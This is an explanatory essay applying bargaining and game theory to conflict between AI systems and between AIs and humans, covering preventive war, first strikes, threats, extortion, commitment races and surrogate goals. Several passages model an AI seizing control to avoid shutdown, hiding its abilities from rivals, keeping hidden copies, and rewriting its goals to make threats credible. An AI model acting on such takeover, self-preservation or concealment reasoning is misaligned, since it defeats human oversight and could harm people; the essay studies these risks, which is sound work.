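In a preventive war, a side that expects to become relatively weaker attacks while it still has good odds. Suppose A and B contest an income of 100 now and 300 later, and whoever wins a fight now takes all 400. A would win with probability 0.6 now but only 0.3 later, because B is growing faster, and a fight costs A 10. Attacking now is worth 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230 to A. If A waits, B can offer it at most 100 today. Later, a fight would be worth only 0.3 × 300 − 10 = 80 to A, so B need not give A more than 80. Waiting is therefore worth at most 180 to A, so A attacks now.

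A binding promise from B would prevent the attack. If B could commit to giving A 130 of the later 300, A would get 230 by waiting and would have no reason to attack. B would keep 170, which is more than it could expect from fighting now (at most 0.4 × 400 = 160, before its own losses). But B would have to keep the promise once it had grown stronger. It could then cut the 130 to 80, and A would accept because a fight would bring it no more.

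Powell's general test for this problem is whether the growth in what the rising side could secure by fighting exceeds the surplus from peace, which is the total to be divided minus what both sides could secure by fighting. If B also loses 10 by fighting, it could secure 150 by fighting now and 200 by fighting later, a rise of 50. The total is 400 and A could secure 230 by fighting, so the surplus is 400 − 230 − 150 = 20. Since 50 is more than 20, any promise large enough to satisfy A would be too large for B to keep.

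Making the fight more damaging for A does little to prevent it. If A's losses from the fight rise from 10 to 50, attacking now is worth 190 and waiting only 140, because the higher losses also weaken A's position in the later bargaining. The advantage of attacking is still 50. In this example, A attacks unless its losses from the fight would be at least 140.

A smaller power shift would prevent the fight. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, waiting would be worth 240 and A would leave B alone. B might therefore gain by limiting its own growth, since it would end up with 160 instead of the 150 it would get from fighting now. Fearon sees this logic in the old European practice of compensation, in which states that gained territory let their rivals gain some too. An AI could do something similar by handing over some of its new chips or accepting a cap on its training, provided that its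 rival could check that it had done so.

According to Fearon, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an attack. Even if the rising side proved beyond doubt that it would never attack, the declining side would still have a reason to fight. So making AIs peaceful, or able to read each other's intentions, would not be enough to prevent this kind of war. The rising AI must also be able to limit what it will demand once it is stronger.

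The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious. German leaders in 1914 feared growing Russian power, but they seem to have hoped Russia would back down over Serbia. Fearon concludes that this fear probably made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

Preventive war is also possible when the prize is a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more. Computing power is such a prize, because an AI that gains chips can bargain harder later. However, Fearon showed in a 1996 paper that the two sides can avoid war if small concessions change the odds of winning only slightly. The stronger side then takes a little at a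 time, and at each step the weaker side is no worse off than if it fought. Powell adds that war is certain only when one concession causes a large jump in the odds. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the jump must be about 25 percentage points. A and B could trade chips in small lots, but a stolen copy of B's weights or a breakthrough in training might cause such a jump.

A may even want to eliminate a rival that is not growing, if deterring it is expensive. Powell quotes President Eisenhower's 1953 letter about staying permanently ready to strike back at the Soviet Union. Eisenhower feared that the cost would eventually drive the United States to war or some form of dictatorship. He asked whether it might then have a duty to start the war at the best moment, but the United States instead paid for deterrence for decades.

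Under each of these motives, A needs only to end B's growth or the threat B poses, and lasting control would do this as well as destruction. Destruction is the better choice only when A cannot trust any arrangement that leaves B able to recover.

### First-strike advantage and the fear of attack

A power shift gives the declining side a reason to attack, while a first-strike advantage gives both sides a reason. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate by punishing anyone who cheats, but the victim can't punish the attacker if the first attack kills them.

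In the dispute over data centres worth 100, where a fight costs A 10 and B 15, any share for A between 50 and 75 prevents a fight if it makes no difference who attacks first. But if A wins with probability 0.7 when it attacks first and 0.5 when B does, A holds back only if it gets at least 60, and B holds back only if A gets at most 65. If those probabilities are instead 0.75 and 0.45, A needs at least 65 but B will accept A getting at most 60, so no division keeps both from attacking. This happens whenever the difference between A's two probabilities, multiplied by the value of the prize, is larger than the combined costs of fighting.

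Offensive weapons do not always have this effect. If attacking takes fewer resources than defending but does not improve the odds of winning, fewer settlements would keep the peace, but Fearon finds no commitment problem. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely and a stalemate less likely, war becomes more dangerous for both sides, and agents that mainly want to survive may take more care to avoid it.

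Fearon also doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every settlement. Europe's leaders apparently held extreme views in 1914 about the value of striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks these advantages more often make other problems worse by narrowing the range of acceptable settlements, which the two sides are then more likely to miss. A history of peace between AIs would be less reassuring if each new model brought new ways to attack.

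Fear can cause a war even when both sides prefer peace to a successful surprise attack. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, asks whether a small initial chance of attack could grow because each side fears that the other will attack out of fear. For example, a householder who meets an armed burglar may shoot because he expects the burglar to shoot out of fear.

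Even if few agents are set on attacking, fear of them can lead agents that prefer peace to strike first. Suppose peace is worth 50 to each agent, attacking by surprise is worth 45, a fight in which both attack is worth 25, and being caught unprepared is worth 10. If A thinks B will attack with probability q, waiting is worth 50 − 40q and attacking is worth 45 − 20q, so A attacks if it puts q above 25%. Suppose also that 10% of agents attack no matter what they expect, another 10% attack if they see more than a 5% chance of being attacked, and a further 15% attack if they see more than a 15% chance. The first group is enough to make the second attack, which raises the risk to 20%. The third group then attacks too, which raises the risk to 35%. This is above A's threshold, so A also attacks.

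Scholars disagree about whether rational agents would be caught in such a spiral. Fearon considers it far-fetched that two states would fail to agree on peace if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk. He also cites an earlier paper by Powell arguing that rational adversaries do not fall into this spiral. But the numerical example depends on A not knowing which type of agent B is, and talking may not help much with that, because a violent agent would also promise peace.

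### Conflict between AIs and humans

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers AIs of roughly human-level power and gives three reasons to expect large power shifts between them and humans. AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may come to improve themselves. The speed of a shift matters as well as its size, because a fast shift gives the declining side less time to find allies or reach an agreement. Goldstein also points out that humans and AIs would be bargaining over power itself. For example, an AI that is allowed to improve itself a little can become a little stronger, and one that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker.

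An AI's incentive to strike a rival AI first depends on how much faster one is growing than the other. If both double their abilities every year, each one's chance of winning a conflict may hardly change. If they learn from the same published research, any lead may not last long. A sudden private breakthrough, or a rumour of one, is more dangerous.

Goldstein also worries that a war may be hard to limit once it starts. In his example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If only one side fights without limits, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Both prefer a limited war, but either will fight without limits if it thinks the other probably will. Human enemies have avoided this with the help of focal points, which are solutions that stand out to both sides without discussion, such as stopping at a coastline or not using nuclear weapons or gas. Many of these limits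 work because they are symmetrical, so that each side spares the other's civilians to protect its own. But AIs may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

Two AIs would be more alike than an AI and a human state. Both would have weights, backups and data centres, so a limit such as "take the machines but leave the last backup" might serve as a focal point. But no such custom exists yet, and each AI would have to guess whether the other had the same limit in mind.

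*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when an AI would seize control to avoid being shut down. The AI gets a reward of 1 in each period it runs, and in each period there is some chance that people shut it down permanently. It can instead give up one period's reward and a further amount C to take over, after which it can never be shut down. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, obeying is worth about 50 and taking over is worth 99 − C, so the AI takes over if C is less than about 49. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk, it takes over only if C is less than about 3.7. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50% risk, it would not take over even if C were zero.

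Saklakov concludes that peace can be an equilibrium only if the AI would be worse off attacking. Otherwise, people expect an attack and try to shut the AI down first. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt ends in shutdown and C is 1, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 needs a 52% chance of success for attacking to be worthwhile.

The model also treats the risk of shutdown as fixed, although people could change it. If they could bind themselves never to shut the AI down, obeying would be worth 100, more than the 99 from a takeover with C at 0. Even an AI that cared nothing for people would then leave them in charge. But the promise would have to be extremely reliable, because with C at 1, a shutdown risk of about 1 in 5,000 per period is enough to make a takeover the better choice. The same calculation applies to two AIs if the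 risk of shutdown is read as the risk that B destroys A. Saklakov only conjectures that, in a world of several AIs, one that would gain from seizing power could destabilise all the others.

### One powerful AI or many

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future in which one AI controls everything with a future in which several AIs keep a fairly stable balance. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask which is more likely. They assume that the first highly capable AI plans an attack on the others, and that the next one prepares a defence. The first AI wins if

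attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. If the second AI is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, an attack that takes 30 days to prepare comes too late, but one that takes 10 days succeeds.

The first AI has an advantage in this model because the second must both make up the lag and prepare. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also note that cyberattack tends to be easier than defence when both sides invest little. If each side finds one flaw in the defender's software, the flaws are probably different, so the attacker's stays open. With enough investment, the defender can find and fix most of its flaws and may then gain the advantage. The lag should also shrink as more developers build similar systems.

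An attack that could succeed may still not be worth trying. Suppose an AI, A, values sole control at 100, coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 50. Attacking is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 20%. If the survivors would destroy A after a failed attack, making failure worth 0, the chance must be above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect the first AI to attack in most cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

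Their prediction changes when there are more AIs and none of them knows whether it is ahead. An AI that may be behind is less likely to attack successfully and has more reason to defend itself. To gain sole control, it must also defeat every rival. If A has an independent 80% chance of beating each of five rivals, it has only a 33% chance of beating all five. With the values above, A would still attack if failure were worth 50 but not if it were worth 0.

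Whether AIs can defend themselves matters more than how many there are. In the argument for a war of elimination, A has no way to protect itself, so waiting only adds enemies, and a growing number of rivals is a reason to attack sooner. Here, more rivals are a reason to defend, because waiting is much less harmful to A if it can build a defence that works.

### Sabotage

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states and concludes that there is a significant risk they will go to war before one of them develops superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a less violent possibility, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that a state can sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as strikes on data centres.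 Because every leading state is vulnerable to such sabotage, the threat may deter all of them from making a bid.

Sabotage disables a rival rather than eliminating it, because the rival keeps its scientists and can rebuild. In the example of preventive war, A attacks because its chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.3. If sabotage slowed B enough to keep A's later chance at 0.5, waiting would be worth 240 before the cost of the sabotage, compared with 230 for war, so A would prefer sabotage if it cost less than 10. But A might have to repeat the sabotage as B recovered, and B might take the first attempt as the start of a war. Sabotage also fails if A cannot see B's progress in time.

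### Copies and retaliation

An AI is harder to destroy than a gunslinger because it can keep copies of itself. A. Nobody admits that hidden or dormant copies would make a rival difficult to finish off, and suggests that the attacker would wait until it could reach all of them or, if it could not, would hunt and suppress the remaining copies over a long period. But waiting gives the rival time to grow, which the attack was meant to prevent.

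If B has 100 copies and A has an independent 99% chance of finding and deleting each one, A destroys them all only 37% of the time. If the chance per copy is 95%, A succeeds less than 1% of the time. Assuming independence favours B, though, because a flaw shared by all the copies could let A delete them together. A stored copy is also harmless until somebody runs it, so copies protect B much better against being destroyed than against being disabled.

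Striking first is worth less if copies of the rival could survive and retaliate. In the example of preventive war, attacking is worth 230 to A and waiting is worth 180. If there is a 20% chance that some part of B survives and does 300 worth of damage to A, the value of attacking falls to 170, so A waits. An automatic system or an ally could also do the damage, so B may be able to deter an attack even if no part of B would survive it.

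Secure backups also give an agent less reason to attack out of fear. In the example of mutual fear, A attacked if it thought B was more than 25% likely to attack, because A's payoff from being caught unprepared was only 10. If backups raise that payoff to 35, waiting is better for A whatever it expects B to do. Backups that protect an agent without helping it to attack therefore make peace more stable.

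Schelling (1980) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that concern about surprise attack may be a reason to allow each side more missiles rather than fewer. Suppose each side needs ten surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile fired has an even chance of destroying one of the enemy's. If both sides have ten and one fires them all, the other is left with about five, too few to deter the attack. If both have forty, it is left with about twenty, which is enough. Limiting each AI to one copy of itself, to keep it easy to control, might likewise make a first strike by another AI more attractive.

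### Third parties

A fight between two agents also changes how vulnerable they are to other agents. The winner may be too damaged to resist a third agent, or others may join forces against it before it becomes too strong. A three-way duel shows how much this can matter.

Three players take turns to shoot until one is left. A hits one time in three, B two times in three, and C every time. A shoots first, then B, then C, and each may miss on purpose. If A aims at C, the most dangerous opponent, and hits, B shoots next and A survives with a probability of only 1/7.

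A does better by missing on purpose. B then shoots at C, because C would otherwise shoot B. If B hits, which happens two times in three, A faces B alone and shoots first, which gives A a 3/7 chance of surviving. If B misses, C shoots B, and A gets one shot at C with a 1/3 chance of hitting. A's overall chance of survival is 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40%.

| A's first shot | A's chance of survival |
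|---|---|
| Miss on purpose | 25/63, about 40% |
| Aim at C | 59/189, about 31% |
| Aim at B | 50/189, about 26% |

When A misses on purpose, B survives with probability 24/63 and C with only 14/63. C is the best shot but has the lowest chance of surviving, because being the strongest makes it a target. An AI that leads its rivals may therefore try to hide its abilities, an idea the dark forest argument takes much further. A weaker AI may want the leaders to fight each other.

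The puzzle simplifies by assuming that the players know one another's accuracy, cannot form alliances and must fight until one is left. If they cared only about survival and could all stop shooting, peace would be an equilibrium, since everyone would live and nobody could do better by shooting. It would last only while each player trusted the others not to shoot. The advantage of the weak player, A, also depends on having two stronger opponents who see each other as the greater threat. If B and C were copies of the same AI, or had agreed to eliminate A first, A would only waste its shot by missing on purpose.

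### Agents that want to do harm

So far, A has attacked only to gain income or safety, but some agents might also value the harm itself. In the dispute over data centres, suppose each agent is spiteful and counts half of the other's losses from fighting as its own gain. A's net loss from fighting then falls from 10 to 2.5 and B's from 15 to 10, so the bargaining range shrinks from 50–75 to 57.5–70. If each counts all of the other's losses, the range shrinks to a single point, 65. If they are any more spiteful, no division satisfies both, even with full information and binding agreements.

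An unforgiving agent wants to punish a rival for past conduct, even when further punishment would not change anyone's behavior. Suppose two AIs cooperate, and in each period there is a 2% chance that an accident looks like an attack. If one of them never forgives, cooperation lasts 50 periods on average and then ends permanently. A forgiving agent could investigate, accept compensation and resume cooperating.

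Competition during training could produce both traits. Suppose developers test two AIs together and keep the one with the higher score. An AI that gives up 1 point to lower its rival's score by 3 gets ahead by 2, so this method selects for spite. With 100 AIs, harming one lowers the average score of the other 99 by only about 0.03, so the spiteful AI falls behind. Selection for spite is therefore strongest when a few agents compete directly and only their relative scores count. Even then, an AI might learn only to win the contest, without wanting to harm anyone outside it.

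Unforgiving agents might become more common because they deter exploitation. If other agents in training exploit any partner that forgives them, the unforgiving ones will score better and developers will keep them. They may seldom have to punish anyone during training, because the others have learned not to exploit them. Their unforgivingness would cause problems later, when they met agents that did not know their reputation, or when an accident looked like an attack.

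## How do threats give one agent influence over another, and how do they fail?

Unlike an unforgiving agent, most agents that make threats want a rival to fear a punishment that they would rather not carry out.

Agent A can use a threat to stop agent B from doing something, such as attacking A's data centres, which is deterrence, or to make B do something, such as handing over chips, which Schelling called compellence. Deterrence is usually easier because B can comply by doing nothing. A compellent threat needs a deadline, or B can keep delaying. B must also believe that A won't make another demand afterwards.

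### Why B may not believe A

An agent never has to carry out a threat that succeeds. Suppose agent A demands chips worth 20 from agent B and threatens to cut B's power, which would leave B worse off by 30 and A by 5. If B complies, A gains 20 and leaves the power on. If B refuses, A would lose 5 and gain nothing by cutting the power, so it does better to back down. B can predict this, so it refuses. B would comply only if it thought A was more than two-thirds likely to cut the power, because B would lose 20 by complying and 30 if A acted.

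*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI with the same problem. The AI wants Alice to be nice and threatens to punish her if she is mean. Alice ignores the threat because punishing her after she has been mean would only waste the AI's resources. Promising her a reward fails too, because the AI would rather keep the reward once she has done what it wanted.

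As Schelling noted, the target must also expect to avoid the punishment by complying. If B sees a 40% chance that A will cut the power even if it complies, its expected loss from complying is 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 32. Its loss from refusing is at most 30, so B refuses even if it is certain that A will punish it.

Some threats are credible without any special effort. In the earlier dispute over data centres, A would rather fight than keep its small share, so B has good reason to believe A's threat. A reputation for carrying out threats can also make them credible, and losing 5 to punish B is worthwhile for A if it persuades even one later rival to hand over 20. But B may refuse to give in for the sake of its own reputation.

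A's threat to destroy B is less credible the more useful B is to A. If ruling B is worth 800 to A and destroying it is worth 300, as in one of the earlier cases, A would lose 500 by carrying out the threat. A threat to disable B for a week would be more believable.

### Chicken and the missing steering wheel

A can make a costly threat credible by removing its own ability to back down. The game of Chicken shows how this works. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version with these payoffs, where the first number in each cell is A's:

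| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If neither driver can commit in advance, there is an equilibrium in which each drives straight one time in six. They crash one time in 36, and each has an expected payoff of about 2.67. But if A throws its steering wheel out of the window while B is watching, B gets −9 if it drives straight and 1 if it swerves. B swerves, and A gets 5. A gains by giving up its option to swerve, but only if B notices and can still swerve.

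An AI might bind itself to a course of action by editing its own code or by handing the decision to another program with fixed instructions. Clifton points out in a research agenda that transparency can prevent such commitments or encourage them. If agent B monitors agent A closely, B may catch A building a device that would bind A. But A also has less reason to bind itself if B cannot see it happen.

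### Extortion in repeated games

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a way to build a threat into a simple rule for repeated play. In their main example, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. A looks only at the last round and then cooperates with these probabilities:

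| Last round | Chance that A cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| A cooperated, B defected | 1/2 |
| A defected, B cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever B does, the long-run average scores sA and sB then satisfy

sA − 1 = 3 × (sB − 1).

A's gain above the mutual-defection score is therefore always three times B's. In general, if each player scores P under mutual defection and A picks an extortion factor χ (here 3), their scores satisfy sA − P = χ(sB − P).

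The rule works because, over a long game, A must start cooperating as often as it stops. Let v1, v2, v3 and v4 be the fractions of rounds that end in each of the four outcomes, in the order of the table. A cooperates in a fraction v1 + v2 of rounds, and its rule makes this equal to (11/13)v1 + (1/2)v2 + (7/26)v3. Collecting the terms and multiplying by 26 gives

−4v1 − 13v2 + 7v3 = 0.

The numbers −4, −13, 7 and 0 are also the values of (A's score − 1) − 3 × (B's score − 1) in the four outcomes. When both cooperate, for example, the value is 2 − 3 × 2 = −4. The long-run average of this expression is therefore zero, so A's average score minus 1 is three times B's average score minus 1, as A wanted. Press and Dyson proved the general result with determinants, so game theorists call such rules zero-determinant strategies.

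B's best reply is to cooperate in every round. A then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73, while B averages 1.91. If B always defects, both get 1. A can demand only so much, because a higher factor leaves B with less reason to cooperate. At a factor of 10, B averages only 1.31 by always cooperating.

Press and Dyson expect that an opponent that simply adjusts its play to raise its own score will end up cooperating fully, as it did in all their numerical trials. An opponent that models A might refuse instead, hoping that A will lower its demand. But if A has fixed its rule and "gone to lunch", as they put it, refusing hurts B without lowering the demand, because A can no more give way than a driver with no steering wheel.

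B can fix its rule too. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identified "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. Some are generous, such as a rule that makes B's score fall short of the cooperative score of 3 by exactly twice as much as A's does. The last column shows the results when B uses this rule against A's.

| Extortion factor | Scores of A and B if B always cooperates | Scores of A and B if B is unbending |
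|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 and 3.00 | 3.00 and 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 and 1.91 | 2.20 and 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13 and 1.31 | 2.05 and 1.11 |

Against this rule, A does best with a factor of 1, which is a fair split. But if A uses a factor of 3, B gets 1.40, whereas yielding would have given it 1.91. B's refusal is therefore also a threat that harms B when carried out, and B benefits from it only if A adapts before B does.

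Chen and Fu also found that extortion can backfire in harsher games, where a lone defector and its victim together get less than two players who both defect. Scores in these games can fall below the mutual-defection payoff, and the formula then multiplies A's losses just as it otherwise multiplies A's gains. For example, with a factor of 2 and a mutual-defection payoff of 0, A averages −0.4 when B averages −0.2.

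Extortioners do badly against each other. Each insists on gaining three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything, so both get 1. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) explains that more cooperative strategies can therefore invade a population of extortioners. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* finds that in large populations extortioners are only a temporary stage, though they help to move the population from selfishness towards cooperation. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) finds that when players meet mainly their neighbours, unbending players suppress extortioners, however much the extortioners demand.

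Hilbe and colleagues also had 60 people play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what their opponent was. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortionate programs and 68% against generous ones. Refusing to cooperate with an extortionate program cost people money, but it cost the program about 2.6 times as much.

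*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result for longer games in which people knew they were playing a computer. Once they had learned how the program played, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. Perhaps people saw no point in punishing a program that would not change. If so, an AI could extort more when others know it follows a fixed rule than when they hope to change its behavior.

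### Commitment races

If A gains by fixing its rule before B does, B has the same incentive. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this race to commit first could lead advanced AIs into disaster. The argument concerns agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about, including who is to blame for it. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating and give in to credible threats themselves.

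A is ahead in this race if B learns about A's commitment before making its own, regardless of which agent acts first by the clock. B can even fall behind by thinking too carefully about A, because once B works out that A has committed, B does best to yield. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows little about the other, which is when it is most likely to commit to something foolish.

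With the Chicken payoffs, both drivers are worse off when each can throw out its wheel than when neither can. Suppose each must first decide whether to do so, without seeing the other's decision. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both do, they crash. If neither does, they play the ordinary game, which has an expected payoff of 2.67 for each. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each throws out its wheel about 19% of the time. The overall chance of a crash rises from 2.8% to 5.4%, and each driver's expected payoff falls from 2.67 to 2.35.

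Agents with good intentions may still come into conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to punishing bullies, but they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units. A values every unit equally, while the value to B rises with the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives A about 67 units and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62. If A has committed to demanding 67 units and B to allowing A no more than 62, they go to war over a difference of about 5 units.

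The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could add a clause that drops the demand if the other has made an incompatible one, but an AI may leave this clause out for fear that a rival who sees it will demand more.

To the objection that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this problem, Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may lead AIs to bind themselves before they are wise enough to do it well. Another objection is that damaging threats are fairly rare among people. But people usually worry about their reputation and about retaliation, while an AI may have less to fear from its victims and may be able to bind itself by changing its code, as people cannot do with their own minds. Kokotajlo is not certain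 that the problem is big.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposes a way to limit the damage when demands clash. Before seeing the other's commitment, each side commits to demanding a share of a pie and to a graded punishment. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the portion left for it, plus half a point more for every point by which the punisher's own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%, so they lose only 6% of the pie.

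The same rule leaves both agents with much less when their demands are further apart. If both demand 60%, each gets 20%, and if both demand 67%, nothing is left. The post originally argued that AIs could avoid rash commitments by refusing to simulate each other until they had decided. Its author later found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent may do better by yielding to rivals that committed without knowing it would yield, and if agents yield in such cases, committing blindly becomes a winning strategy again.

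### Rewriting one's own goals

Miller and colleagues argue that an AI might change its goals in order to bargain better. They think competition could therefore weaken the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In their view, a more intelligent AI would see more reasons to adjust its goals.

In the dispute over chips, A would lose 5 by cutting B's power and nothing by backing down. If A rewrites its goals so that breaking its word counts as a loss of 6, it will carry out the threat if B refuses, so B will hand over chips worth 20. A never has to cut the power, so it gains 20 even by its original goals. Such a change makes sense only if A cares how others treat it and they can at least partly see its goals.

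B could defend itself in the same way, by making itself hate giving in to blackmail. A blackmailer that knew this would probably leave B alone. B might also want protection against threats of extreme harm that are almost certainly empty, because an AI that maximises expected utility might pay someone who threatens astronomical harm even if it thinks the chance is one in a trillion.

These changes can go wrong. Suppose two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. An agent that cannot bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will both get nothing. Blackmail is also hard to define. A demand for $80 looks like blackmail and a request for $50 looks fair, but a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays is also making a conditional demand, and an AI that refused all such demands could not buy the coffee.

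Rivals may not believe that agent A has permanently changed its goals, because A could hide a program that restores the old ones later. Self-modification also makes reputation a weaker reason to keep promises, because an agent that breaks one could rewrite itself to become trustworthy again.

A series of goal changes can turn an AI against its original goal. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants thumbtacks both adopt a half-and-half goal so that they can trust each other. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Both agree because, by their current goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make together outweigh the lost paperclips. The first AI now works to rid the universe of paperclips, and the stronger AI has gained something close to control without a fight. To prevent this,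 an AI could accept only changes that also look good by its earlier goals, but its allies may then trust it less.

### Surrogate goals

An agent could make threats against it less harmful by changing its own goals. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that makes itself hate green paperclips. Enemies that want to hurt it would then make green paperclips, which would still serve its original goal of making paperclips.

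A surrogate goal applies this idea to bargaining. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, whose AI agent bargains for him. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $500, his agent refuses three times in ten, and Alice carries out her threat whenever it refuses. Bob then loses an average of $150 from the advertisements.

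Bob now gives his agent a surrogate goal, which makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. The agent still refuses three times in ten, so her costs and her chance of success stay the same, but Bob loses nothing when she carries out the threat. Alice keeps her influence over Bob, who still has to leave the market the other seven times.

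For this to work, Alice must believe that the agent has the new goal. Burning money must cost her no more than the advertisements would, and the agent must be as likely to give in to the new threat as to the original one. If it took the new threat less seriously, Alice would go back to threatening advertisements. Even when both threats work equally well, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly more resistant to the original threat, but this might backfire if Alice didn't understand the arrangement.

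Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal, using 101 invented scenarios and models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Simply telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked much better, as did splitting the task into three separate steps: detecting a surrogate threat, translating it into the ordinary threat, and responding to the translation. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

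These tests covered only one side of the bargain, since no second agent had to decide whether to trust the surrogate goal. The victim could also do nothing except give in or refuse, while real victims have more options. For example, Bob might answer negative advertisements with positive ones, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which do this no matter how the agents would otherwise have bargained. The agents therefore do not have to agree on what is fair or who would have won. Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement.

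Such agreement is often what stands in the way. In Chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve and so reject an offer of 3 each. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the drivers keep these expectations but play for milder stakes. In their example, B has an extra option, conceding, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never concede on its own, because swerving always gives it more. The drivers bind themselves to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, reveal their words together and then follow this table:

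| Words of A and B | Old payoffs | What they now do | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | B concedes and A pays B 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | B concedes and A pays B 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | B concedes and A pays B 4 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged. A driver that would have dared before should therefore write "dare" now. In the equilibrium where each driver dares one time in six, real crashes fall from one game in 36 to about one in 86, and each driver's expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

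The drivers keep some risk of a crash because it preserves their bargaining positions. If they replaced the crash with a payoff of 3 each in the original game, daring would always be better than swerving. Both would dare, and a driver who had expected 5 would be worse off.

If B cannot concede, there is no surplus to share, but the drivers can bring in an outsider. They agree never to crash and, if both write "dare", to pay the outsider 24 between them, which is the amount a crash would have destroyed. Each driver then ends up at −9, the same as in a crash. An outsider who expects both to dare one time in 36 would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for the right to this payment, and the drivers share that money.

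Agents can also agree on what to do if talks fail. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that make their usual demands but switch to a less wasteful outcome if those demands clash. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AIs negotiate over a successor's values. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and the second would trigger a doomsday device if talks failed. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if these clash, each tries to take over without the device, which is still bad but less destructive.

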